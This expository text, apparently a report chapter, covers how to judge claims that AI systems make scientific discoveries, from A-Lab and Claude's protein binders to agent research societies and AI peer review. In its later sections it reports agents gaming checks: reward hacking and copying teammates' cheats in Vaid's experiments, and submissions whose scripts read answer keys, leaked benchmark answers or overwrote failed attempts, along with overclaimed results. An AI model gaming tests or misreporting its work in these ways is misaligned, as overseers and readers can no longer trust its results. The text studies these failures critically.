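Early discovery programs such as BACON demonstrated their abilities by rediscovering known laws. Since the laws were not new, King values BACON for showing that part of discovery can be broken down into explicit search steps. Rediscovery is a convenient test because the result can be compared with the right answer. But it is weak evidence that a language model can make discoveries, because the model may reproduce the answer from its training data. The people who set the task also know the answer, and may unknowingly choose data or wording that leads to it.

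In a prospective test, the system answers a question before anyone knows the answer. Recalling training data helps much less on such a question, so a correct answer is stronger evidence that the system can make discoveries. For example, if a system that can make discoveries gets a known result right 90% of the time, and one that mostly recalls its training data does so 75% of the time, a correct answer has a likelihood ratio of 1.2. It raises a 10% belief that the system can make discoveries to only 12%. If the two systems are right 60% and 5% of the time on an open question, the ratio is 12 and the belief rises to 57%.

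Checking a discovery claim by laboratory experiment only works if someone records the prediction before the experiment and counts the failures. If a system proposes 100 drugs and its developers announce the one that worked, readers also need to know how many of 100 drugs chosen by ordinary methods would have worked.

A single successful experiment can be a fluke. In *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot*, Roper and colleagues (2022) call a result repeatable if the same laboratory gets it again under identical conditions, reproducible if other laboratories get it under similar conditions, and robust if it holds under a wide range of conditions.

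### Eve's test of published cancer claims

Roper, King and colleagues used the drug-screening robot Eve to check claims made by human scientists. Software searched 12,260 papers for statements that a drug changes the activity of a gene in breast cancer, and the researchers selected 74 of high medical interest. Two teams then tested these on Eve, using two breast cancer cell lines. They found significant evidence of repeatability for 43 statements (58%), and of reproducibility or robustness for 22 (30%).

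The other 52 statements could still be true. If a test detected a true effect 80% of the time, two independent tests would both detect it only 64% of the time. A gene may also respond to a drug in one cell line but not another. However, both teams used the same robot, Eve, so a fault in it could have affected both sets of results. This makes the study a weaker test of reproducibility than one in a separate laboratory with its own equipment.

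These figures are still a useful baseline for AI systems. A discovery system whose claims often failed to replicate in a second laboratory would be unreliable, but not obviously worse than this part of the human literature.

### A-Lab and the reading of X-ray patterns

A-Lab, a self-driving laboratory in Berkeley, California, makes inorganic powders. Szymanski and colleagues (2023) reported in *Nature* that the lab had made 41 new compounds in 17 days, out of 58 that it attempted. Calculations had predicted that the targets would be stable. Language models trained on published recipes suggested which ingredients to mix and how to heat them. If a suggested recipe produced too little of the target, an active-learning algorithm proposed another.

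Nobody could have looked up whether these syntheses would work, so this was a prospective test. Whether A-Lab passed depended on how accurately it identified the contents of each crucible.

It used X-ray diffraction. X-rays of wavelength λ reflect strongly from a crystal only at angles θ that satisfy Bragg's law,

λ = 2d × sin θ,

where d is the distance between repeating layers of atoms. Each crystal therefore produces its own pattern of peaks. Machine-learning models compared the measured pattern with patterns calculated from crystal structures, and proposed which substances were present. For a target that nobody had made before, the software had to calculate the pattern from the predicted structure. A second program then performed a Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a model of the mixture until its calculated pattern fits the measured one, and estimates how much of each substance the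 powder contains. If the target made up most of the powder, the run counted as a success. The same estimate decided whether A-Lab tried another recipe, so a misreading could end the search as well as enter the paper.

Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, examined each claimed product and concluded that A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They found errors in the automatic fits and judged that automated Rietveld analysis was not yet reliable. They also found that the predictions neglected disorder: each predicted structure gave every element its own positions in the crystal, whereas in real crystals similar elements often share positions at random. They estimated that two thirds of the claimed successes were probably disordered compounds that were already known.

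A simplified example shows how software can miss this. Suppose a crystal has layers of metal atoms 4 ångströms apart (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre), and X-rays of 1.54 ångströms hit it. If two metals occupy the layers at random, the first peak appears at 22° on the usual scale, which shows 2θ. If the metals alternate, the structure repeats only every 8 ångströms, and an extra peak appears at 11°. Atoms scatter X-rays roughly in proportion to their number of electrons. Ignoring everything else in the crystal, the strength of the extra peak relative to the first is

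((a − b) / (a + b))²,

where a and b are the electron counts of the two metals. For magnesium (12) and iron (26), this is 14%, so a careful reader would notice if the peak were missing. For manganese (25) and iron (26), it is 0.04%, which would disappear in the noise. A program that considers only the alternating structure will then report a good fit, even if the powder is the familiar random mixture.

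Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, responded to the criticism by saying that the paper was meant to demonstrate what an autonomous laboratory can do, and accepted that a person could analyse the patterns better. This is a fair defence of the robots, which did mix and bake the powders, but not of the claim of 41 new materials, which depended on the analysis. *Nature* corrected the paper about two years after publication. Sisson (2026) writes in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, a *Scientific American* article, that outside researchers had questioned both whether the materials were new and whether the data supported the claims. Anyone who trained a model on the original list of successes before the correction would have used disputed labels.

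Newer models may interpret instrument data better. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Opus 5 received a contract laboratory's raw files for one compound. Claude put the purity at 96.4%, and the laboratory had measured 96.33%. For a follow-up measurement, Claude first reported that four signals had disappeared, then checked its work, found that only two had, and reached the same conclusion as the laboratory's chemist. This was a single routine sample, and the laboratory already had the answer. A compound nobody has made before, as at A-Lab, is harder to analyze because the software has no measured pattern to compare it with.

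### Faults in automated runs

Many problems at A-Lab are more mundane. As Sisson describes it, the robots work through the night, and a jammed rack, a spilled sample or an empty ingredient container stops the run. The robots cannot always reset themselves, so a sleeping graduate student gets an e-mail and a Slack message, and can log in from bed, look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem. Early on, Ceder's team had to attach a fake finger to one machine so that the robots could start it.

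Faults that let a run continue are more dangerous than faults that stop it, because they can produce false results, while faults that stop the run only delay the work. For example, part of a sample may spill and the rest still go into the furnace. Sisson says A-Lab works roughly 100 times as fast as a human researcher. At that rate, a fault that goes unnoticed for one day can affect as many experiments as a person would do in about three months.

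### Claude's protein binders

A protein binder is a protein that sticks to a chosen target protein. Many drugs work by binding to a target, so designing a binder is an early step in some drug projects. In August 2026 Anthropic published a test of binder design by two of its models, Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested the proteins.

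The models used publicly available programs for designing proteins and predicting their structures. They also received internet access, a collection of papers and a prompt of about 30,000 tokens (word fragments) on how to design proteins. Once a run had started, people approved access requests, kept the computers running and ordered the finished designs, but gave no scientific advice. Each run had to produce 30 designs per target.

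| Model and set-up | Time and computing limit | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8, all targets in one session | 48 hours, 12,500 GPU hours | 22.6% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, all targets in one session | 48 hours, 12,500 GPU hours | 26.7% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, one target per session | 24 hours and 2,500 GPU hours per target | 35.1% |

Of 1,320 designs, 354 (26.8%) bound, and at least one design worked for 14 of the 15 targets. According to Anthropic, 10% to 15% is typical of protein design campaigns. Working on one target at a time seems to help, but the separate and joint sessions also differed in compute and targets. Fifteen separate sessions could use up to 37,500 GPU hours, three times the limit for a joint session, and two of the targets appeared only in separate sessions.

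The binding measurements were more careful than those behind most discovery claims. Adaptyv measured binding at five concentrations and in duplicate, without knowing which model had designed which protein. It excluded a sixteenth target because the target protein seemed to be clumping. Anthropic adds that this target showed non-specific stickiness, which can make a protein look like a binder when it is not. At A-Lab, by contrast, the system that made the powders also assessed whether the synthesis had succeeded.

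The strength of binding is usually given as K_D, the concentration of binder at which half of the target molecules are occupied. At a concentration C, the occupied share is

C / (C + K_D).

Claude's best binders beat the winners of five of the six Adaptyv competitions, all but the one for the Nipah virus. Against RBX1, a protein that helps mark other proteins for destruction, the best design from an earlier public competition had a K_D of 25.7 nanomolar, and Claude's best had 3.9. At a concentration of 10 nanomolar, the competition design would occupy 28% of the target and Claude's would occupy 72%.

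Success rates ranged from zero to 90% depending on the target, so averages over different sets of targets are hard to compare. Comparisons on the same target are more informative. On RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs bound when it worked on that target alone, compared with 3.7% of the competition entries. On TREM2, another competition target, 80% of Claude's designs bound, compared with 38.3% of the competition entries. But no expert team worked with the same prompt, tools and computing budget, and many competitors probably had far less of all three. The experiment is strong evidence that the proteins bind, but weaker evidence that Claude designs them better than experts would with equal resources.

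Claude could also have drawn on designs it remembered, since researchers have studied most of the targets extensively. To reduce this risk, Anthropic added two targets from recent competitions and told Claude to make sure its designs were original. For one of these targets, 15-PGDH, the best published design had a K_D of 1.7 micromolar. Claude's best had a K_D of 33.4 nanomolar, which is about fifty times tighter, so it is unlikely to have been a remembered design.

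The failures do not follow a simple pattern. None of the 90 designs against maltose-binding protein, which has a smooth surface with little to grip, were confirmed to bind. Opus 4.8 succeeded against TNFα, an inflammatory protein that several expert groups had struggled with. The more capable Mythos Preview did not, and Anthropic does not know why.

Both companies have an interest in good results, since Anthropic sells the models and Adaptyv sells laboratory tests. Anthropic has released the prompts and data so that others can repeat the work, though it does not offer protein design in its general-access model, Claude Fable 5. The duplicate measurements are evidence of repeatability, but reproducibility has not yet been established. Anthropic plans further experiments to confirm the success rates and binding strengths.

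Adaptyv describes the campaign as an "open-loop experiment" because Claude did not see the results and design a second batch. The campaign therefore tested how well the models propose molecules, but not whether they learn from failed designs or carry errors from one round into the next.

### Robin and Co-Scientist

People ran the experiments that Robin and Co-Scientist proposed. The 2026 paper on Robin by Ghareeb and colleagues concerns dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin suggested treating it by helping a layer of cells behind the retina take up and clear debris, and proposed drugs that might do this. It then analysed the laboratory results and proposed further candidates. One of them, ripasudil, which doctors already use for glaucoma, increased the uptake. Robin also proposed a follow-up experiment on gene activity. Its analysis identified higher activity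 of ABCA1, a gene for a protein that pumps fats out of cells, as a possible part of how the drug works.

Here the system used results from one round to plan the next, an ability the binder campaign did not test. The experiments confirmed an effect on cells in a dish, but they cannot show whether ripasudil slows the disease in people.

Gottweis and colleagues (2026) tested Co-Scientist in three areas. In one, it proposed existing drugs as treatments for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and some of them inhibited cancer cells in the laboratory at doses that patients could plausibly receive. In another, it proposed targets for treating liver fibrosis (scarring). Drugs aimed at these targets reduced signs of scarring in organoids, small clusters of cells that imitate an organ.

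In the third test, Co-Scientist explained how certain pieces of DNA spread between species of bacteria. Its explanation matched one that microbiologists had worked out but not yet published. This is stronger evidence than rediscovering a textbook result, because the finished answer was not in the literature. However, the test was not strictly prospective, because the people who posed the question knew the answer and could have hinted at it in the wording.

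Experts helped choose which of Co-Scientist's leukaemia proposals to test. The positive results show that the system can generate useful candidates, but not what share of all its proposals would succeed.

### 950 agents and a disputed discovery

On September 23, 2026, Anthropic announced that agents running on Claude had made its new biology laboratory's first discovery. *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (Anthropic, 2026) compares the discovery to CRISPR, which scientists first noticed as an odd repeated sequence in bacterial DNA and later turned into a gene-editing tool.

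The agents searched for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Zhang Mengran (2026) in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, a single prompt started about 950 agents, which worked in parallel for 21 hours. They narrowed nearly 200,000 enzymes to about 3,500 candidate systems, and then to 20. In the raw DNA next to the gene for an unusual enzyme from a virus that infects bacteria, one agent found evenly spaced repeats. It compared the enzyme with known families, counted the repeats, searched the literature and passed the case to the human scientists.

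In Anthropic's paper *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues call the systems array-associated reverse transcriptases (ART). Each consists of a reverse transcriptase, a partner gene and a row of repeated units about 200 DNA letters long. Human scientists at Anthropic found that the repeats are highly active when the virus infects *Staphylococcus* bacteria, and that they produce a set of separate RNA molecules. Nobody at Anthropic knows what the systems do.

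That gap is the main reason some biologists called the result routine. O'Donnell (2026), in *MIT Technology Review*, quotes a biologist's widely shared post, which said that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part. On this view, the discovery comes from working out what the cluster does. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of the article, names the biologist as Lucas Harrington and reports that the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed the post. Harrington wants AI companies to set a high bar now, so that people appreciate it when an AI system finds a truly new biological mechanism.

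Feng Zhang, a CRISPR pioneer, was more favourable. Science and Technology Daily reports that he saw the work as an exciting example of AI agents contributing to biology, and thought the repeats worth studying further. Yoon and colleagues argue that ordinary genome-search software sorts sequences by features that people specify in advance, so it misses other oddities. A human expert might notice them, but cannot read billions of sequences. This argument is largely compatible with Harrington's view. Spotting the repeats may be routine for an expert who happens to look at the right stretch of DNA, but getting a machine to look at so many stretches can still be an advance.

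A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said that his team had already found the pattern. According to the Turkish news agency Anadolu's (2026) summary of his interview with the *New York Times*, the team had worked on these enzymes for four years without publishing. Mestre had regularly used Claude in his research for the last three of those years, and he believed that he had given it important information about the system in these conversations. He asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or partly from his work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that Claude was not trained on users' input, and that its molecular biology team had no access to such conversations. Mestre said that he would stop using Claude anyway.

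### Truth, novelty and credit

The dispute involves three easily confused questions, the first of which is whether the finding is true. There is little doubt that the repeats exist, because anyone with the DNA sequence can count them. The evidence that they produce separate RNA molecules comes from Anthropic's own laboratory, and another group still has to reproduce it.

Anthropic's statement that no published work describes the system and Mestre's statement that his team had found it earlier can both be correct, because "new" can mean either unpublished or previously unknown. A literature search by an agent can only establish that a finding is unpublished. It also misses findings whose parts are all in print but have not been put together. King's example is Don Swanson, who in 1986 linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome, a circulation disorder, by connecting two bodies of research that had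 not cited the link.

Credit for the discovery depends on how the agents found the repeats. Yoon and colleagues report that the session transcripts show Claude identifying them by examining the DNA directly, and they trace this behaviour to signals inside the model that respond to repeated DNA. This is good evidence of how the agent noticed the pattern during the run, but weaker evidence about whether something in the training had made it more likely to look there. Repeating the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre began discussing his work with Claude would test this directly. If that model flagged the same repeats, his suspicion would be much less plausible. If it didn't, that would show little, because an older model is also weaker.

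No public evidence so far shows that Claude drew on Mestre's conversations. The enzymes are in databases that both teams could search, and scientists often find the same thing independently. But outsiders cannot verify Anthropic's denial because they cannot inspect the training data.

The three answers also affect one another. If Mestre's team found the system independently, his claim weakens Anthropic's case for novelty but supports the finding, because two groups saw the same pattern. If Claude had learned of the system from him, the observations would not be independent, and their agreement would be much weaker evidence for the finding.

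Nobody disputed who had done the work in A-Lab's case, but critics denied that the materials were new and that the software had identified them correctly. The evidence for the protein binder claims is strong, but it is harder to decide who deserves credit for them. The models chose and combined the tools, but human researchers had built those tools, and people at Anthropic supplied the long prompt.

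Even a proof can leave open how important a result is and who deserves credit for it. In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved a mathematical problem with a million-dollar prize. *Media Monitor* describes an article that accepted the solution but questioned whether it was the result mathematicians cared about most. *Media Monitor* also reports that one mathematician accused the models of using his work without credit.

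### What a check costs in different fields

In mathematics, the truth of a result can at least be quick to check. If an agent writes its proof in a formal language, a proof checker can verify every step, and people only need to confirm that the formal statement matches what they meant. Anthropic points out that most recent AI discoveries have come from areas where verification is fast, citing agents that solve several of the problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős every month.

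*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik et al., 2026) contrasts biology and medicine with fields where checking a candidate takes almost no time or money. In those fields, a system can generate huge numbers of candidates and keep the ones that pass. In biology and medicine, each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

Suppose a system generates 10,000 candidates, of which 10 are right. A proof checker would find the 10 in one pass and reject the rest. Now suppose the only available test is an experiment that passes 80% of the right candidates and 5% of the wrong ones, and the laboratory retests whatever passes.

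| Round | Experiments needed | Right candidates left | Wrong candidates left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 8 | 500 |
| 2 | 508 | 6.4 | 25 |
| 3 | 31 | 5.1 | 1.2 |

After one round, fewer than 2% of the surviving candidates are correct. Raising the share to 80% takes three rounds, which also eliminate about half of the correct candidates. The calculation assumes that the rounds are independent, but rounds that share a faulty instrument are not. Later rounds therefore provide much stronger evidence when another laboratory runs them, which is why evidence of reproducibility adds so much to evidence of repeatability.

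An accurate experiment may still answer only part of the question. According to Adaptyv, before a binder can become a medicine, the protein must remain stable and be practical to manufacture, have the intended effect in living cells, work in more realistic models such as organoids, and finally prove safe and effective in patients. Each step is harder than the one before. Claude's binders have passed the early test of binding. Ripasudil has shown an effect in cells, and Co-Scientist's liver targets have shown one in organoids.

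Claude designed its binders in sessions of 24 or 48 hours, but laboratory validation takes weeks, and a faster model would shorten only the design stage. When a laboratory cannot test everything, Zitnik and colleagues would have scientists choose what to test, while the AI system keeps a record linking each result to the hypothesis that produced it.

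## What groups of AI agents do when they research together

Laboratories can test only a small share of the results that discovery systems produce, so developers have started to let agents check one another's work. Human science similarly relies on researchers to review, repeat and cite each other's findings. A group of agents may catch errors that a single agent would miss, but an error can also spread through the group.

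*AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) describes an early system in which groups of agents could upload their reports to a shared server and retrieve those of others. Schmidgall and Rehaan Ahmad later led a much larger study, *A Society of AI Scientists* (2026), in which 936 agents shared such a server for twelve weeks. Maier (2026) describes that study in detail in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

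### Twelve weeks on a shared server

The society began with one human-run laboratory and grew to five, then 35. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. The agents, about two thirds of which ran on Claude models, wrote 936 studies and exchanged around 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had created. Most experiments trained or examined fairly small language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code. A ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the output files behind them, which makes it harder to report a number for the wrong experiment.

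The agents developed some good habits in reporting errors and negative results. About a third of the agents in the first laboratory (20 of 62) openly corrected their own claims before publishing the paper, often within hours of announcing the result. Only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. By contrast, the agents that Gunsilius and colleagues asked for a compelling finding often reported a significant effect where none existed. Incentives probably explain part of the difference, though the tasks and models also differed.

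Agents also checked the papers' main findings by recomputing them from the saved output files, and they reproduced every claim they tested. This shows that the papers reported those results accurately, but not that the experiments were sound.

### Null results and overclaiming

The agents were worse at interpreting their results. Maier reports that 552 abstracts contained a null result, and that 68% of these treated a non-significant result as proof of no effect. That is about 375 abstracts, or 40% of all those the society wrote.

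A statistically non-significant result does not show that a method has no effect. Suppose a new training method raises a model's accuracy by 2 percentage points, and an experiment measures the gain with a standard error of 1.5 points. The result is significant at the 5% level only if the measured gain exceeds about 2.9 points, which happens in roughly 27% of experiments. The other 73% miss the effect. If an experiment measures a gain of 1 point, its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.9 to 3.9 points, so the data are compatible with a small loss or a substantial gain. To show that a method makes no practical difference, researchers need the whole interval to lie within a range they consider negligible.

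Human researchers often make the same mistake. It could do extra harm in a society of agents because other agents may read "no effect" on the server and abandon a good idea. After a false positive, someone may at least use the method and find out that it does not work.

The agents also founded a journal, which flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. That is close to the 78% of traces in AutoResearchEval whose papers overstated their results, though both figures depend on AI judges. Some agents mistook technical problems for a discovery. They once plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

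### Text-only referees and an editor who read the code

One laboratory started the *Journal of Agent Research* in the final week. Its agents wrote 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees, or about 4 cents each. When the referees stopped during a credit outage, the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it had found a serious problem in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
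- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
- A script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

A hundred seconds after the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the reported accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

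The journal's ordinary referees saw only the text. In a test with 16 flawed drafts, they caught the flaw in 11. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because these disclosed the limitation that referees look for. The objection was therefore only 1.1 times as likely for a flawed draft as for a corrected one. If a paper had a 50% chance of being flawed, the objection would raise that to 52%. The disclosures made the corrected drafts an unusually hard test, and the referees might raise fewer false objections to papers that never had the flaw.

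*PaperAnchor* (2026) tested text-only AI reviews of papers in which five numbers in the prose contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten reviews quoted at least one of the wrong values, but the scores barely fell, so an editor who looked only at the scores would miss the errors.

Referees' criticisms are more useful when someone tests them. A guest editor at the agents' journal turned 276 criticisms into scripts and ran them on the submitted data. The tests overturned a paper's headline conclusion for 77 of the 156 criticisms labelled major (49%) and 24 of the 120 labelled minor (20%). The referees were fairly good at suggesting what to check, but their labels did not reliably predict which conclusions would fail. An editor who rejected every paper with a major criticism would have been wrong about half the time, and one who ignored the minor criticisms would have let through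 some serious errors.

### The comparison with human papers

Ahmad and colleagues compared 202 agent studies with 202 human preprints on similar subjects from the same months. Two Gemini models rated the full texts, with the authors' names removed, on a 10-point scale.

| Quality rated | Agent score minus human score |
|---|---|
| Match between claims and evidence | +2.08 |
| Experimental rigour | +2.01 |
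| Detail for reproducing the work | +1.27 |
| Significance | −0.30 |
| Novelty | −0.39 |

According to Maier, the agents' overall advantage over the human papers came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replicating results. Overall scores for the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from those of the human papers. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) therefore overgeneralizes when it reports that the agents' research was more rigorous than that of humans.

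The comparison is also weaker because both raters read only the text, so they could not have noticed a script that overwrites failed attempts. Elsewhere in the study, all 21 text-only judge set-ups failed a simple check using text with its words scrambled. A high score for matching claims to evidence is hard to reconcile with the 68% error rate on null results, unless the raters mistook a cautious tone for a correct interpretation.

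Two models from one company are also likely to have similar preferences. Removing names does not hide a paper's style, so if both models prefer orderly, detailed prose, both sets of ratings would favour the agents. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested whether judges from three model families favoured work from their own family, and notes that its test cannot detect a preference that all the judges share. Ahmad and colleagues used two raters, both Gemini models, so they could not even compare families. Most of the agents ran on Claude, though, so the raters were mostly not grading their own family's work.

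In a second comparison, which relied less on overall impressions, Ahmad and colleagues looked at the agents' largest topic, continual learning, which means teaching a model new tasks without losing its earlier abilities. They compared 125 of the agents' studies with 166 papers accepted by major conferences. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 20% of the agent studies. A proposed fix beat the strongest existing method in 76% of the human papers and 11% of the agent studies. Most agents only diagnosed a problem in a test environment they had built themselves.

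This gap is large, but the two groups were not selected in the same way. Conferences favour new methods that beat old ones, and their accepted papers leave out many failed attempts by people, whereas the agents' server included everything. A fairer comparison would use either unselected human projects or only the agents' best work. The results also do not mean that AI systems cannot produce new ideas. *No. 036*, a newsletter about AI in science, reports that in the same month mathematicians were organising to understand a formally verified proof from an AI system that nobody could yet follow (Torres, 2026).

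The way the society shared information may have made its work less original. In controlled trials, agents that could see one another's scores converged on an early leader instead of exploring alternatives. Chains of citations were also no deeper than expected by chance, so there was little sign that agents built on a line of work over several studies.

### Agents as authors and reviewers at a conference

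Agents4Science, the conference that accepted Trehan and Chopra's jailbreak paper in 2025, had tried AI authors and reviewers on a smaller scale. Unlike in the society, people co-wrote papers with the agents and reviewed the best submissions.

*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) is the organisers' account of a conference that received 253 complete submissions. Three 2025 models, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, each scored every paper from 1 to 6. The 79 papers that averaged at least 4 went to human experts, who did not see the AI reviews, and the organisers accepted 48.

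The three models' average scores differed widely, from 2.30 for GPT-5 to 3.0 for Claude and 4.23 for Gemini. On the 79 papers that experts also scored, GPT-5's scores differed from the expert's by an average of 0.91 points, Claude's by 1.09 and Gemini's by 2.73. Gemini called one paper "technically flawless", while the human reviewer suspected that its authors had reported only the positive results. Because experts saw only papers that the models had rated highly, the comparison does not measure how many good papers the models rejected.

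The AI reviewers caught some real errors. All three noticed that the abstract of one paper contradicted its contents, and one reviewer found a statistic that was 0.0148 in the text and 0.005 in a table. The organisers also ran an automated search for every cited work. It found all the references for only about 44% of submissions and flagged at least one reference that may have been made up in each of the others.

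Bianchi and colleagues conclude that accepted papers involved more human guidance. Submitting authors reported that AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 23.3% of all submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. That is about seven accepted papers, compared with the eleven expected at the overall rate, so the difference could easily be due to chance. AI did most of the work at every stage in almost the same share of all submissions (56.7%) and accepted papers (55.3%).

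Opinions on the agents' ideas varied. The astrophysicist Risa Wechsler, who helped review the submissions, told Science News that the papers she saw were technically correct but "neither interesting nor important" (*A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science*). She warned that technical skill can hide poor scientific judgment. Silvia Terragni, an engineer at Upwork, was more hopeful. She had asked ChatGPT for ideas based on her company's problems, and one idea became one of the conference's top three papers.

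### Copying a teammate's cheat

Agents that read one another's work can also learn bad practices from it, such as reward hacking, which is getting a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how the work is graded. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested this in 17 experiments with 20,111 agents in total. Each experiment was preregistered, with its design and predictions fixed before it began.

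Each agent received a programming problem and a file of tests, one of which expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents to tamper with the tests or write code for specific test inputs, and told them to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing a program that returned the wrong answer for that test's input.

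When working alone, 7% of agents running on GPT-5.6-Luna cheated. Agents in teams could also open a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, labelled as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33% of agents in teams cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one line in the team instructions, which said the system would accept any code that passed the visible tests. The next table combines several experiments with the same model.

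| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |
| An accepted cheat and a warning from an honest agent | 82% |
| An unlabelled cheat and the same warning | 20% |

Two explanations fit these results. The label may act as permission to cheat, which would explain why removing or reversing it reduces cheating. Agents may also learn from the shared record that cheating works and how to do it, which would explain why many copied a cheat even after a reviewer had rejected it. If the second explanation is partly right, the system should probably remove cheats from the shared record as well as catch them. Vaid did not test that remedy.

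How often agents copy cheats depends heavily on the model and the set-up. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. That result may not hold for other Claude models, since Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. In another of Vaid's experiments, agents copied 48 of 84 cheats written by other agents but only 11 of 84 written by the experimenters.

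Cheating could also carry over to a new problem. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on the next problem, where the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had not seen one. Most of this effect disappeared when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with rates of 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where each saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. But no agents cheated when these networks moved on to a second problem.

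In these programming tasks, no honest solution could pass the faulty test, and the rule against cheating was explicit. In research, someone whose experiment fails can usually report a null result, and it is often unclear whether an analysis is dishonest. Vaid also planted the initial cheat in most of the experiments. The 94% is therefore not an estimate of how often research agents would copy misconduct.

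The mechanism could still operate in research. A shared server shows agents which papers passed review, and they may copy an accepted paper whose script looks up the answers. The opposite happened in the agents' journal, where the editor warned about leaked answers before publication and an author withdrew a paper almost at once. This fits Vaid's finding that warnings work much better before a cheat is accepted, though a single withdrawal is weak evidence. Vaid also cites a case study in which some research agents reported a cheat to the group but had no way to stop it from spreading.

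### Why agreement between agents is weak evidence

A group of reviewers is more reliable than one reviewer only to the extent that its members make different mistakes. Suppose each of three reviewers catches 70% of serious flaws. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss a flaw 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. Now suppose that 20% of flaws are of a kind that their common model never notices, and that each reviewer catches 87.5% of the rest. Each still catches 70% overall, but all three miss a flaw

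0.2 + 0.8 × 0.125³ ≈ 20%

of the time. Adding a hundred more reviewers would not bring this below 20%. If half of all papers were flawed and these reviewers never objected to a sound one, a paper that all three approved would have a 17% chance of being flawed, compared with 2.6% for independent reviewers.

Agents built on one model family share blind spots because they were trained on the same data by the same methods. If the data contain a common misconception, or the training never rewarded a particular check, every agent has the same gap. Making one agent the author and another the critic does not change their training. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of stock-trading advice from language models, notes that models with common training data, designs or prompts tend to fail on the same questions. The models in that study agreed without communicating. In a protein-design project that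 Torres summarises, a separate reviewer agent helped, but it shared assumptions with the agents whose work it checked.

AI reviewers from different model families also overlap in their criticisms. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* compared human reviewers with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. When the researchers paired each criticism from one AI reviewer with each from another, 21% of the pairs made the same point, compared with about 3% for human reviewers. Part of this gap arises because AI reviews contained about four criticisms and human reviews about nine, so a single match between two AI reviews is a larger share of the possible pairs. After adjusting for this, the overlap between AI reviewers was about three times that between humans, instead of six or seven times. One AI reviewer raised about 27% of the points that a human reviewer made. Three together raised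 46%, compared with the 61% or so expected if they overlapped only by chance.

Newsroom America's *When eight AI reviewers agree on the wrong answer* (2026) describes a study by Wei and colleagues in which models from eight families reviewed 1,404 conference submissions. Together, the models agreed with independent human ratings about as well as 2.4 to 3 human reviewers would. When the models read one another's reviews, their ratings moved closer together but no closer to the human ones.

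Wei and colleagues also had nine models decide whether to accept each paper. All nine disagreed with the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they had AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they had the original human reviews. This difference exaggerates the weakness of the AI reviews, because the conferences had based their decisions on those same human reviews. The decisions are also an unreliable standard of correctness, since in two experiments at the NeurIPS conference, a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first had accepted.

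Blind spots can also come from the scaffold. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) examined four AI systems that searched company filings for limits on borrowing. The systems agreed well with one another, but all four missed an estimated one in eight of the filings that stated such a limit. Shared rules caused these misses, including the rules the scaffold used to select passages for the systems to read. Using four different models would not have helped them find limits in passages that none of them received.

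### Keeping the checks independent

Törnberg (2026), in *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, recommends choosing reviewers from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and recording each judgment before the reviewers see one another's. MoltJournal, Törnberg's experimental journal for agents, uses reviewers from different model families when it can. Station, a research environment described in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), mixes models from three companies and at first keeps each new agent away from the group's shared knowledge. This should reduce the crowding around an early leader that Ahmad and colleagues observed.

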